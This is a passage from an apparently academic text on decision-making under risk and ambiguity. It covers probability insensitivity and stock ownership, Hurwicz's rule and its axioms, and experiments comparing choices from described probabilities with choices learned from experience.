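The physicians were clearly less insensitive about the stock market, where they had no special training, but the difference for Covid-19 was too small to separate from chance. Few of them would have been epidemiologists, and in April 2020 nobody knew much about the disease. The advantage on stocks persisted after Gao and colleagues allowed for education, income and investment experience. Still, 83% of the physicians had a doctorate and only 6% of the others did, so the effect of being a physician is hard to separate from that of schooling. The survey firm charged over $100 to recruit each physician and about $6 for each of the others, and if the participants' own fees differed as much, the physicians may have taken more care.

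### Stocks and insurance

Many households own no shares, although standard models predict that almost everyone should own some. Insensitivity could be part of the reason. It gives extra weight to both crashes and booms, which would cancel out for someone who felt gains and losses equally. Suppose that €1,000 in shares could gain or lose €500 at the extremes, and each extreme gets an extra weight of 0.1. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, as in Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the extra weight on the boom adds 50 to the value of the shares and the extra weight on the crash subtracts 112.5, so the shares become less attractive. Crashes also tend to be larger than booms.

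In the Dutch survey with coloured balls, 20% of people owned shares or share funds. Dimmock and colleagues found that people whose insensitivity was one standard deviation higher were 2.8 percentage points less likely to own any than others with the same income, wealth, education, financial knowledge, risk aversion and trust. That is about a seventh of the ownership rate, and as large as the effect of having €23,000 less in financial assets. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.07), but it nearly doubled, to 5.4 points, among the 330 people who passed the consistency checks. More insensitive people were also 2 points less likely to own a private business.

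Ambiguity aversion had no overall relation to share ownership in that survey, but it was related to ownership among the quarter of people who said they didn't know whether shares, bonds or savings accounts give the best long-term return. For them, the effect of one standard deviation more aversion was about 10 points more negative than for everyone else.

The American results were almost the reverse. Insensitivity had no detectable relation to share ownership, although the sample was several times larger. People with one standard deviation more ambiguity aversion were 1.6 percentage points less likely to own shares, and the overall ownership rate was 23%. The difference was 5.8 points among people who answered consistently and had at least $500 in financial assets. Dimmock and colleagues suggest that insensitivity mattered more in the Netherlands because stock market crashes there were worse.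 In the three worst years of the 2000s, the Amsterdam exchange fell by 21%, 36% and 52%, while the main American index fell by 13%, 23% and 38%.

The later Dutch data help separate insensitivity from ambiguity aversion, because the ambiguity-averse and ambiguity-seeking types are about equally insensitive. The ambiguity-averse were 23 percentage points less likely than near-neutral people to own risky assets, and 8 points less likely after von Gaudecker and colleagues adjusted for wealth, education, numeracy, risk aversion and other characteristics. For the ambiguity-seeking, the gap was 10 points before these adjustments and less than 2 points after them, which is indistinguishable from zero. Tax and other administrative records of people's assets gave much the same results. So the combination of insensitivity and aversion seems to keep people out of the stock market, and there is little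 sign that insensitivity does so alone. The link in the earlier Dutch survey may be real, but the evidence for it comes from only 666 people, each measured once.

The Dutch investors who were more insensitive about a particular asset were less likely to own it, though the link weakened after controlling for financial knowledge and education. Ownership could instead reduce insensitivity, since people learn about the shares they own. Bets on coloured balls avoid this problem because owning shares doesn't teach people what is in a box.

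Insurance is a simpler test, because it concerns only an unlikely bad outcome, which insensitive people should overweight. About 8% of the Americans had insurance for long-term care, such as a nursing home. People who were one standard deviation more insensitive were one percentage point more likely to have it, an increase of an eighth, whereas ambiguity aversion made no detectable difference. The link with ordinary health insurance was weaker and disappeared among people who answered consistently. This weakens the explanation only slightly, because many Americans get health insurance from an employer or the government without choosing it.

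## Choosing by the best and worst outcomes alone

About half of the Dutch panel responded weakly to the likelihood of stock market events. The neo-additive line also has room for a person who does not respond at all. With s = 0, expected utility drops out of the formula and leaves

V = c·u(best) + (1 − c)·u(worst)

This is the economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule. At c = 0 it becomes maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. At c = 1 it becomes maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome. Between 0 and 1, a higher c means more optimism.

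The rule makes the weighting function flat, with w(p) = c for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone with c = 0.3 and utility equal to money values both a 1% chance and a 99% chance of €100 at €30. She would therefore prefer a 1% chance of €101 to a 99% chance of €100. The rule fails for stated probabilities, but its defenders meant it for choices in which a person cannot assign probabilities.

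### The argument from complete ignorance

Hurwicz proposed the rule in a three-page note in February 1951. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, he was mainly interested in the whole family of rules that look only at the best and worst cases, including rules in which the weight c changes with the size of the outcomes. He found a set of modest-looking principles that lead to this family, and Kenneth Arrow helped him tidy up the proof. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) take complete ignorance to mean that no prior information gives any state of the world a special position, and they do not assume a fixed list of states.

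Suppose you draw a ball from a box and know nothing about the colours inside.

1. You can win 100 if the ball is red, or 100 if it is not red. You have no reason to favour either bet, so they are equally good.
2. "Not red" is the same as "green or some other colour". A finer description gives you no new information, so a bet on red is as good as a bet on "green or other".
3. There are now three states, and again you have no reason to favour any of them. Swapping "other" for "red" in the second bet should therefore make no difference, so "green or other" is as good as "red or green".
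4. It follows that a bet on red is as good as a bet on red or green.

An option that pays 100 on red, 60 on green and nothing otherwise never pays less than the bet on red and never pays more than the bet on red or green. Those two bets are equally good, so the option must be as good as either. The same holds if the 60 is a 5 or a 95, so only the best and worst outcomes matter. If you divide "not red" into 99 colours instead of two, a bet on one colour is as good as a bet on the other 99.

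### What each principle rules out

The steps above show that the middle outcomes drop out, but they do not show how to combine the best with the worst. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, supplied that part while he was still at the start of his career as a mathematician. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates his theorem. A person who follows all of the principles in this table must use Hurwicz's rule with a fixed c:

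| Principle | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent ranking | Adding an option does not change how the others compare | Minimising regret, because a new option changes how far the others fall short of the best one |
| Relabelling | Swapping the names of the states changes nothing | Thinking one state likelier than another |
| Splitting | Dividing a state into several changes nothing | Treating all states as equally likely |
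| Weak dominance | An option that is better in every state is preferred | Indifference between all options |
| Linearity | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, changes nothing | A c that varies with the size of the outcomes |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds all along a series of options cannot reverse at its limit | Breaking ties in V by some further test |

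Relabelling alone is compatible with the older rule of Laplace, who gave every state the same probability when there was no reason to do otherwise. Splitting rules it out. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example of the problem with Laplace's rule. One option pays 8 or 2 depending on the state, and another pays 1 or 7. With two equally likely states, the averages are 5 and 4, so the first option wins. If the second state is split into two states with identical payoffs, the averages become 4 and 5, and the second option wins, although nothing about the world has changed.

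Laplace's rule satisfies the attractive principle that giving every option the same bonus in one state should not change the ranking. Milnor showed that this principle, together with consistent ranking, relabelling and weak dominance, leads to equal probabilities. Hurwicz's rule violates it. With c = 0.3, a sure 40 beats an option that pays 0 in state A and 100 in state B, which is worth 30. If both options pay 100 more in state A, the second pays 100 for sure, while the first pays 140 or 40 and is worth only 70, so the preference flips. Sinn (1980) argued for equal probabilities under complete ignorance partly because he found the existing axioms too technical to persuade anyone. The choice between the two rules depends on whether a person finds it worse for the ranking to depend on how she divides up the states or on a bonus that all the options share.

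Milnor's convexity principle also singles out maximin. It says that if two options are equally good, a third option that gives the average of their utilities in every state must be at least as good as either. For example, if one bet pays 0, 0, 100 in three states and another pays 0, 100, 0, their average pays 0, 50, 50. Hurwicz's rule with c = 0.4 values each bet at 40 but their average at 20, so it violates convexity, as it does with any c above zero. But convexity amounts to a preference for hedging, which ignorance alone does not require.

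Maskin points out that averaging the utilities of the best and worst outcomes requires utilities derived from choices between lotteries with known probabilities, which is odd for a theory that does without probabilities. When he no longer assumes such utilities, the theorems that yield Hurwicz's rule and equal probabilities fail, but a version of the maximin theorem still holds.

The reliance on a list of states is easier to remove. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, assume that a person knows only the set of possible consequences of each action. The only decision rules that then satisfy their two axioms are those that depend solely on the best and worst consequences.

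The argument works only if you are completely ignorant of the probabilities. If you know that red has a 1% chance, the first step fails, because a bet on red is no longer equivalent to a bet on "not red". You can still split "not red" into 99 colours with a 1% chance each and relabel those as you please, but that doesn't make the two bets equivalent again. Even believing that the winner is more likely to be among nine of ten colours than to be the tenth is enough to rule out complete ignorance. Hardly anyone who bets on a stock index or tomorrow's temperature is completely ignorant in this sense. The argument can therefore justify Hurwicz's rule only in rare cases, and it gives no reason to expect people to use the rule in ordinary ones.

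### The dominance objection

The main objection to the argument is to its fourth step. A bet on red or green wins whenever a bet on red wins, and also wins on green, so most people would say that it is better, not equally good. This follows from strong dominance, which says that an option that is never worse and sometimes better should be preferred. Hurwicz's rule satisfies the weak form in the table, because an option that is better in every state has a better best outcome and a better worst outcome. It violates the strong form, and for the same reason it treats a 1% and a 99% chance of a prize as equally good when probabilities are known.

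Gustafsson proves that no rule can satisfy all of strong dominance, transitivity, relabelling, splitting and independence from added options, essentially by the four steps above. He concludes that splitting must be rejected. The usual objection to Laplace's rule, that it depends on how a person divides up the states, then applies to every plausible rule. Defending Laplace's rule still requires saying which division is right. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them, but he admits that this would probably create an enormous number of states.

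Jean-Yves Jaffray and Michèle Cohen had instead given up the transitivity of indifference. In *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance* (Jaffray and Cohen, 1980), they keep the idea that changes in the description of the states should not matter, and find that indifference then cannot be transitive. In the example, red would be as good as "green or other", which would be as good as "red or green", but "red or green" could still be better than red. Their rules consider only the extreme outcomes to a first approximation, and the events that produce them have a smaller, second-order effect. This is a much more believable description of people than the pure rule, since someone who says that two bets feel about the same will usually still take the one that wins more often if that is the only difference. In *Approximations of rational criteria under complete ignorance and the independence axiom*,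 Cohen and Jaffray (1983) looked for rules of this kind that are almost transitive and also satisfy Leonard Savage's independence axiom, which is close to the bonus principle. They found that only rules that maximin or maximax can at least partly approximate meet these conditions.

A third repair gives weight to the middle outcomes. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) orders an option's outcomes from worst to best and assigns a fixed weight to each position, say 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for three states. An option that pays 0, 60 and 100 is worth 42, and one that pays 0, 10 and 100 is worth 32. If all the weights are above zero, strong dominance holds. This rule is equivalent to rank-dependent utility with equally likely states, where w(1/3) = 0.3 and w(2/3) = 0.5, so the repair reintroduces probabilities.

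The axioms proposed for this rule make it weight all states equally, which turns it into Laplace's rule. One axiom says that if two options are each as good as a counterpart, the sum of the two is as good as the sum of their counterparts. Suppose there are two states, A and B. Relabelling the states makes no difference, so a bet that pays 1 in A is as good as a bet that pays 1 in B, and each is as good as some sure amount x. The two bets add up to a sure 1, so 2x = 1 and x = 0.5. The same reasoning gives equal weights when there are more states. To allow unequal weights, the axiom would have to apply only to options that rank the states in the same order.

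### Total doubt or disregard of probability

A person with a flat weighting function may know the probabilities and ignore them, or she may have no confidence in any probability. Chateauneuf and colleagues interpret the neo-additive line in the second way, as doubt about a best estimate, and a short calculation shows why this doubt gives the same formula.

Suppose that a person's best guess is a distribution π, but she considers any mixture s·π + (1 − s)·q possible, where q can be any distribution at all. The expected utility of an option under such a mixture is s times its expected utility under π, plus (1 − s) times its expected utility under q. It is lowest when q puts everything on the worst outcome and highest when q puts everything on the best:

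lowest = s·EU + (1 − s)·u(worst)

highest = s·EU + (1 − s)·u(best)

If she gives the highest figure a weight of c/(1 − s) and the lowest the rest, the average is s·EU + c·u(best) + (1 − s − c)·u(worst), which is the neo-additive formula. For an event with a best guess of 50%, s = 0.4 means that she considers any probability from 20% to 80% possible. With s = 0, the range is 0 to 100% for every event. Her best guess then drops out of the formula, and she chooses by Hurwicz's rule because she has no confidence in that guess.

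Total doubt about a stated 1% chance makes no sense unless the person suspects a lie, but it is at least possible with ambiguous events. The range has width 1 − s for every event, so the model predicts that the width equals the index a if the person weights known probabilities linearly. In the weather experiment, the ranges that students reported were on average only between a half and two thirds as wide as a. Their doubt was therefore far from total, and they were more insensitive than that doubt would make them.

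Someone with s = 0 can use information about likelihood only to decide which events are possible. In Chateauneuf and colleagues' model, even an event with zero probability can supply the best or worst outcome if she doesn't rule it out. The rule is therefore very sensitive to which events she rules out. Suppose she owns a house worth €300,000 and has c = 0.3, with utility equal to money. She will pay up to €210,000 to insure against a meteorite strike if she counts one as possible, and nothing if she doesn't. Nobody pays that much for such a policy, so any realistic version of the rule must assume that people rule out remote events, and the formula does not specify when they do.

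### Bets on unknown colours

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, set out to see how well Hurwicz's rule explains choices in a version of Ellsberg's problem. They expected it to do well. Their decks of cards had a known share of red cards, and the rest were black or white in an unknown mix. For each person they looked for two thresholds:

- the share of red at which she is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black
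- the share of red at which she is indifferent between a bet on "black or white" and a bet on "red or white"

In this setting the rule applies to the range of probabilities that the known facts allow. If the share of red is R, the chance of black lies between 0 and 1 − R, so a bet on black is worth c·(1 − R). Setting this equal to R gives a first threshold of c/(1 + c). A similar calculation gives (1 − c)/(2 − c) for the second:

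| Rule | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hurwicz, c = 0 (maximin) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hurwicz, c = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Hurwicz, c = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Black and white equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Three choices placed each threshold in one of eight intervals between 0 and one half. Participants made 24 choices, and the computer picked two of them to play for money. These paid an average of $22 in the first version, at Harvard. To remove suspicion, Binmore and colleagues counted out the cards for a practice bet in front of everyone, used a shuffling machine and had a participant turn over the winning card. The second version, with 76 people in London, described the bets differently. The third removed pairs of bets that a participant could have combined to cancel out the ambiguity.

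About a third of the observations fell in the four cells, out of 64, around the point where both thresholds are one third. Random answers would have put about 6% there. Maximin fit the answers very badly. An ambiguity-averse person who uses Hurwicz's rule should have a first threshold below one third and a second threshold above it. In the third version, 73% of the first thresholds were below one third, but only 48% of the second thresholds were above it. If the experiment had used only the first bet, aversion to ambiguity would have seemed widespread.

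Binmore and colleagues conclude that assuming equal probabilities predicts choices best, and that people are also modestly averse to ambiguity. The evidence against marked pessimism is good, but the evidence against Hurwicz's rule itself is weaker, because with c = 0.5 the rule predicts the same thresholds as equal probabilities. When the researchers fitted a model in which everyone follows Hurwicz's rule with some errors, they could not reject it at the 5% level for a typical c slightly above one half. But a more direct test, of whether the two thresholds mirror each other as the rule requires, rejected the rule in all three laboratory versions.

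The ten-colour boxes in the Dutch survey distinguish the two rules more clearly. A person who uses Hurwicz's rule has a matching probability of c whether one colour wins or nine do, while equal probabilities predict 0.1 and 0.9. Dimmock and colleagues found medians that almost exactly matched the equal-probability predictions, and even the means for one and nine colours were far apart. Complete insensitivity therefore does not describe most people's choices about the simplest unknown events.

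### Losses and strong emotions

The rule might predict choices better when people are frightened. *Experimental comparison of individual behavior under risk and under uncertainty* (Cohen, Jaffray and Said, 1987) compared the same people's choices over gains and losses. An earlier experiment by the same team gave 134 people a chance to win or lose a large sum of real money. A person's attitude to gains did not predict their attitude to losses, either with known probabilities or under complete ignorance. For gains, people generally took the exact probabilities into account. For losses, many used only rough categories of plausibility, and some ignored the information altogether.

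These last people came close to following the rule with real money at stake. But they were a subgroup, and other experiments do not find that losses make people less sensitive to probability in general. Tversky and Kahneman's median student was slightly more sensitive to the probability of a loss than to the probability of a gain. That median could hide a group that ignores probabilities, and a curve fitted to everyone's answers would not reveal it either.

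Psychologists have looked for the same effect in outcomes that arouse strong feelings. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. When the threat was a short, painful electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. If payments are proportional to decision weights, the money answers imply a slope s of about 0.87. The shock answers imply a very flat but nonzero slope of at most 0.31, since a steeper line that fits them would give a 99% chance a weight above one. The payments were hypothetical, and different people answered for each probability.

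In the same paper, 65% of people preferred a 1% chance of a kiss from their favourite film star to a 1% chance of $50, though only 30% preferred the kiss when both were certain. Many Labs 2 (2018), in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known experiments, put this problem to more than 7,000 people and found almost no difference between the two conditions, with the slight difference going the other way. The idea gets more support from *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014), in which people paid less attention to probabilities when choosing between drugs with unpleasant side effects than when choosing between comparable gambles for money. So fear may well make people less sensitive to probability for some outcomes, but the kiss result is too weak to count as evidence, and the shock result shows very strong but not complete insensitivity.

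### What an index near 1 means

Some individuals do look completely insensitive. Von Gaudecker and colleagues estimated insensitivity for each person in each round of their stock market survey. A quarter of the estimates are above 0.84, and one in twenty is above 0.98. At 0.84, a ten-point increase in likelihood has the same effect as a 1.6-point increase in a known probability. At 0.98, it has the same effect as a 0.2-point increase, which is practically Hurwicz's rule.

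Three kinds of people could produce such a figure. Some really use the rule and give about the same matching probability to every event. Others click at random, which also pushes the index towards 1. A third group always picks the same option. If they always take the wheel of fortune, the computer keeps lowering its chance of winning until their matching probability is close to zero for every event, and they seem to follow maximin perfectly, while those who always take the stock market bet seem to follow maximax. Von Gaudecker and colleagues dropped people who always picked the same option only if they also answered unusually fast, which removed 2% of the observations. Slower people who did the same stayed in, and we cannot tell from their answers alone whether they were stubborn, bored or extremely cautious.

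No one who follows a neo-additive rule can have an index above 1, so the many raw indexes above 1 indicate roughly how much error there is in this region. Such errors will also raise the indexes of other people, whose real insensitivity is well below 1, to about 1.

The fitted model removes only some of this error. Differences between people shrank from early rounds to later ones, and at that rate someone who scored 0.98 when the average was 0.58 would be expected to score about 0.72 the next time. The ambiguity-averse type, the most insensitive of the four, has a similar score, so none of the types is close to complete insensitivity.

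The consistency of the answers also implies that most of the people in the two insensitive types responded to likelihood to some extent. Someone with a completely flat line would give an event and a larger event that contains it the same matching probability, apart from error, so whenever the two answers differed, the narrower event would come out higher about half the time. All four types made this mistake much less often.

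Repeating the questions would distinguish people who follow Hurwicz's rule from people who answer at random better than any single index can. Someone who follows the rule should give nearly the same matching probability for likely and unlikely events, and should give it again six months later, while someone who clicks at random should not. People who press one button out of habit would still pass this test unless the questions sometimes swapped the positions of the two options.

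## Choices learned from repeated draws

In almost all of the experiments so far, people read a description of every option before choosing. Outside the laboratory, they more often learn how likely things are by watching what happens, as when someone judges the danger of a busy street from crossing it every day. Psychologists call choices made this way "decisions from experience", and people who make them often seem to give rare outcomes too little weight.

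### Six problems, described and sampled

In an early experiment of this kind, published in 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev had participants choose repeatedly between two buttons on a screen. One button paid $4 with 80% probability and otherwise nothing, and the other always paid $3, but participants could learn this only from the payoffs that came up. Across all rounds, 63% chose the $4 button. When Kahneman and Tversky described this kind of choice to people in 1979, only 20% took the gamble. The rare outcome here is getting nothing, so the gamble is less attractive to people who overweight that outcome and more attractive to people who underweight it.

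The two experiments also differed in another way, because Barron and Erev's participants chose many times and could afford an occasional zero. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, removed that difference. Half of their 100 Israeli students read descriptions of the options. The other half pressed two buttons as often as they liked, with no money at stake, and then made a single choice for real money. Each student faced three of six problems, so each percentage below comes from 25 people. The last two columns give the share who chose as if they underweighted the rare outcome:

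| Options | Rare outcome | Choice if it gets too little weight | Description | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (80%) or a sure 3 | 0 | 4 (80%) | 36% | 88% |
| 4 (20%) or 3 (25%) | 4 | 3 (25%) | 36% | 56% |
| −32 (10%) or a sure −3 | −32 | −32 (10%) | 36% | 72% |
| −4 (80%) or a sure −3 | 0 | sure −3 | 28% | 56% |
| 32 (10%) or a sure 3 | 32 | sure 3 | 52% | 80% |
| 32 (2.5%) or 3 (25%) | 32 | 3 (25%) | 36% | 88% |

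The average is 37% for description and 73% for experience, and the difference could easily be chance only in the second problem. A single choice of this kind does not measure a decision weight, because diminishing marginal utility could also lead someone to prefer a sure 3. But there is no reason to think the students who pressed buttons had different utilities from those who read descriptions, so the gap between the columns needs another explanation.

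### Small samples and recent draws

The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. Someone who draws seven times from a 10% chance of 32 has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32. Of the 25 students, 18 never saw it, so for them that button had paid nothing. One of the 19 students who saw the 32 in less than 10% of their draws chose that button, compared with four of the other six.

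On average, small samples show a rare outcome at its true rate. The few people who see it at all see it too often, since one win in seven draws is 14%. But most people see it too rarely, and a count of choices reflects what most people do.

This experiment may have exaggerated the effect. In the two problems where the rare outcome was a zero with a 20% chance, 49 of the 50 students saw it less often than expected. With fair random draws, that should happen to no more than about two thirds of people who draw at least twice, so something other than chance may have made the zeros scarce. Many later experiments have found the gap, but a meta-analysis of 80 data sets by Wulff and colleagues puts it at 9.7 percentage points on average, compared with 36 here.

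Hertwig and colleagues also found that recent draws mattered more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, while those in the first half predicted only 59%. If people rely on their latest draws, they will underweight rare outcomes even after a long series, because those draws seldom include one. But the students decided for themselves when to stop, and some may have stopped once a run of draws had convinced them. That would make the last draws look influential even if the students remembered every draw equally well.

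### Four causes in one experiment

People who learn from a sample often have worse information than people who read the probabilities. They also face ambiguity, because a sample doesn't reveal the exact odds. They have to remember what they saw, and they see it as a series of events instead of a number. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, separated these causes with 198 people in Nottingham. Each gamble was a deck of 40 cards in two colours, and each colour stood for one of two payoffs. There were five groups:

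- **Description:** people read the percentage of each colour.
- **Full record:** people turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and could see a list of the colours while they chose.
- **No record:** the same, without the list.
- **Unknown deck:** people saw all 40 cards and the list, but did not know that this was the whole deck.
- **Small sample:** the same as the unknown deck, but with only 18 cards.

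Comparing description with the full record shows the effect of how the information is presented. Comparing the full record with no record shows the effect of memory, and comparing the full record with the unknown deck shows the effect of ambiguity. All participants knew both payoffs when they chose.

Cubitt and colleagues first counted choices between a gamble and its average payout. Choices consistent with overweighting the rare outcome were 9.35 percentage points less common in the four groups that turned over cards than in the description group, almost exactly the average gap in the meta-analysis. Of the separate causes, only small samples in which the rare colour came up too rarely had a clear effect. The estimated effects of the others were all in the same direction, but with about 40 people per group the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

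They then used certainty equivalents to estimate each person's utility and decision weights. These are some of the median weights for the better payoff:

| Probability | Description | Full record | No record | Small sample, rare colour seen too seldom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
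| 90% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 97.5% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The middle of the curve hardly depends on how people learned the odds. In every column, a rise from 25% to 75% adds between 0.18 and 0.29 to the weight, instead of the 0.50 that linear weighting would add. The columns differ at the ends of the curve. In the last column, people who valued a 97.5% chance of £16 had turned over 18 cards without finding the single losing one, and their median valuation was almost £16.

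People who saw every card but didn't have the list gave a 2.5% chance much less weight than people who read the description. They may have forgotten the one winning card or paid it little attention. Cubitt and colleagues treat this result as tentative, and with so many comparisons across nine probabilities, a few differences would have appeared by chance.

### Weights from observed frequencies

The choice shares in the Israeli experiment seem to show that people give rare outcomes too little weight, the reverse of the usual weighting curve. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, point out that averaging over people who saw different samples can produce this pattern. Suppose that everyone applies an inverse-S curve to the frequencies she has seen, and that everyone draws five times from a gamble with a 10% chance of $32. About 59% of people never see the prize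 and choose a sure $3 instead. The rest see it in at least a fifth of their draws and choose the gamble. The majority appears to underweight a 10% chance, but only because these people never saw the prize.

To avoid this, Aydogan and Gao had students in Rotterdam draw every ball from urns of 20 without putting any back, so the frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities exactly. They first measured each student's utility with the trade-off method. Then they had each student choose between a gamble and a sure amount, set so that, given her utility, she would find the two equally good if she weighted outcomes by their probabilities. Choosing the gamble therefore indicated overweighting, and choosing the sure amount indicated underweighting.

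The inverse-S pattern appeared in 51% of students who read descriptions and 42% of those who drew the balls, and the reverse pattern in 9% and 23%. The fitted curvature parameter was 0.43 for description and 0.61 for drawing, where 1 would mean no insensitivity, but the uncertainty range for the difference included zero. The two groups differed only at probabilities of 10% or less and 90% or more, which fits the Nottingham results. Kopsacheilis (2017), in *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, let 79 people draw as many cards as they liked and analysed their choices using the frequencies they had seen. They overweighted rare outcomes, but less than people who read descriptions did, and a list of past draws narrowed the gap.

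The role of ambiguity is less clear. Laboratory bets on ambiguous events suggest that people are less sensitive to unknown probabilities, so sampling should increase the weight on rare outcomes. Glöckner and colleagues found this in 2016, but an earlier experiment by Abdellaoui, l'Haridon and Paraschiv found lower weights in general after sampling, which indicates pessimism.

In *Decisions from Experience and from Description*, Aydogan (2017) tries to explain the 2016 result by assuming that people start with a belief about the odds, update it with each draw, and apply a weighting curve to the updated belief. For example, a woman who knows that a prize is possible may start as if she had already seen one win and one loss. After ten draws without a win, she puts its chance at 1 in 12, and an inverse-S curve then raises its weight further. With a weaker starting belief, she would nearly ignore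 the prize. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, found that people also respond to how confident they can be from a sample that one option is better. Both ideas suggest that people know that a sample is weaker evidence than a stated probability.

### Memory for the best and worst outcomes

Small samples can't explain every difference between choices made from description and choices made from experience. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports a gap even for outcomes as likely as heads or tails, which people seldom miss in a short series of draws. Memory is one possible explanation for this gap.

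In a typical experiment by Elliot Ludvig, Christopher Madan, Marcia Spetch and their collaborators, people earn points by clicking on pictures of doors. A low-value pair of doors offers a sure 20 or an even chance of 0 or 40, and a high-value pair offers a sure 60 or an even chance of 40 or 80. In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues, 2026), people whose risky doors had even chances throughout chose the risky door about 20 percentage points more often in the high-value pair than in the low-value pair. The usual explanation is that the 0 and the 80, the worst and best outcomes of the session, come to mind too easily, so people remember the low-value risky door for its 0s and the high-value one for its 80s.

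The weights in rank-dependent utility can't make people more cautious about the low door than the high one, because the better outcome of each risky door has the same rank and the same 50% chance. A utility curve that is steepest near zero could. But a fixed curve can't explain the results when experimenters keep a door the same and change the others. People are more cautious about an even chance of 10 or 30 when the other doors pay more, which makes 10 the worst outcome of the session, than when they pay less, which makes 30 the best.

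The range of outcomes people see first seems to have a lasting effect on their choices. Ludvig and colleagues added a door that paid 5 or 95, amounts outside the range of the other doors. It changed choices between the other doors when it appeared early in the session, even after it was gone, but had no effect when it appeared late.

Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested what happens when an outcome is both rare and the best or worst of the session. One group chose between a sure 4 and a 10% chance of 40, and between the same amounts as losses. Here the rare outcome, 40 or −40, was also the best or worst of the session. The other group chose between a sure 36 and a 90% chance of 40, again with matching losses, so the rare outcome was a 0 in the middle of the range. The shares who chose as if they underweighted the rare outcome were:

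| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Rare outcome in the middle of the range | 91% | 93% |
| Rare outcome best or worst of the session | 76% | 79% |

Rarity therefore mattered more than being the best or worst outcome of the session, though being the best or worst did reduce the underweighting. The comparison probably overstates that reduction, because in the group with the rare 0, the common outcome was the best or worst of the session, which would have made it more memorable and the 0 less so.

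Mason and colleagues reproduced both effects with a simple model in which people recall three past outcomes at random and pick the door with the better average. A random sample of three misses a 10% outcome 73% of the time, which produces the underweighting. Making the best and worst outcomes slightly more likely to be recalled produces the difference between the groups.

### Why it might pay to think of extremes

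Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and Ming Hsu asked whether such a boost could be useful, and they give their answer in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. They start from the fact that a person has time to imagine only a few possible outcomes. If she imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability, she will miss rare disasters. To have an even chance of thinking of a one-in-a-million accident, she would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes.

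Lieder and colleagues propose instead that people imagine an outcome in proportion to both its probability and how much is at stake. Let d be how much better or worse the outcome is, in utility, than what the alternative would give. Then

chance of imagining the outcome ∝ p · |d|

Because this brings important outcomes to mind too often, the person should count each one for less when she adds them up, by a factor of 1/|d|. Her estimate of the option's advantage over the alternative becomes

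estimate = (number of good outcomes imagined − number of bad ones) / (sum of 1/|d| over all those imagined)

If a decision maker could imagine infinitely many outcomes, her estimate would equal the difference in expected utility. With only a few, she can ignore the denominator when choosing, because the sign of the estimate depends only on whether she imagined more good outcomes than bad ones.

Lieder and colleagues give the example of a ticket that wins $99 one time in ten and otherwise loses $1, when the alternative is a sure $1. Let utility equal money. Compared with the sure dollar, winning is 98 better and losing is 2 worse, so the ticket's true advantage is 0.1 × 98 − 0.9 × 2 = 8. Winning comes to mind with probability 9.8 / (9.8 + 1.8), or 84%. If she imagines two outcomes and breaks ties at random, this is how she compares with someone who imagines outcomes as often as they occur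 and averages them:

| | As often as they occur | In proportion to p · \|d\| |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines two wins | 1% (estimate 98) | 71% (estimate 98) |
| Imagines a win and a loss | 18% (estimate 48) | 26% (estimate 0) |
| Imagines two losses | 81% (estimate −2) | 2% (estimate −2) |
| Average estimate | 8 | 70 |
| Takes the ticket | 19% | 84% |

She values the ticket as if its 10% chance of winning had a weight of about 0.72, yet she makes the better choice far more often.

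The first ticket is a favourable case for the p · |d| rule. Suppose instead that the ticket offers a 1% chance of winning $50 and otherwise loses $1, so that the sure dollar is better. Someone using the rule will wrongly take the ticket 20% of the time, compared with 2% for someone who imagines outcomes as often as they occur. Lieder and colleagues derive the rule by minimising the random variation in the estimate, because its bias shrinks faster than that variation as the number of imagined outcomes grows. With two outcomes, the bias is still very large. For the first ticket, the average squared error is about 5,800 for the p · |d| rule and 450 for the other. The argument that people *should* think this way is therefore weakest when they imagine very few outcomes, which is also when the model predicts the largest distortions.

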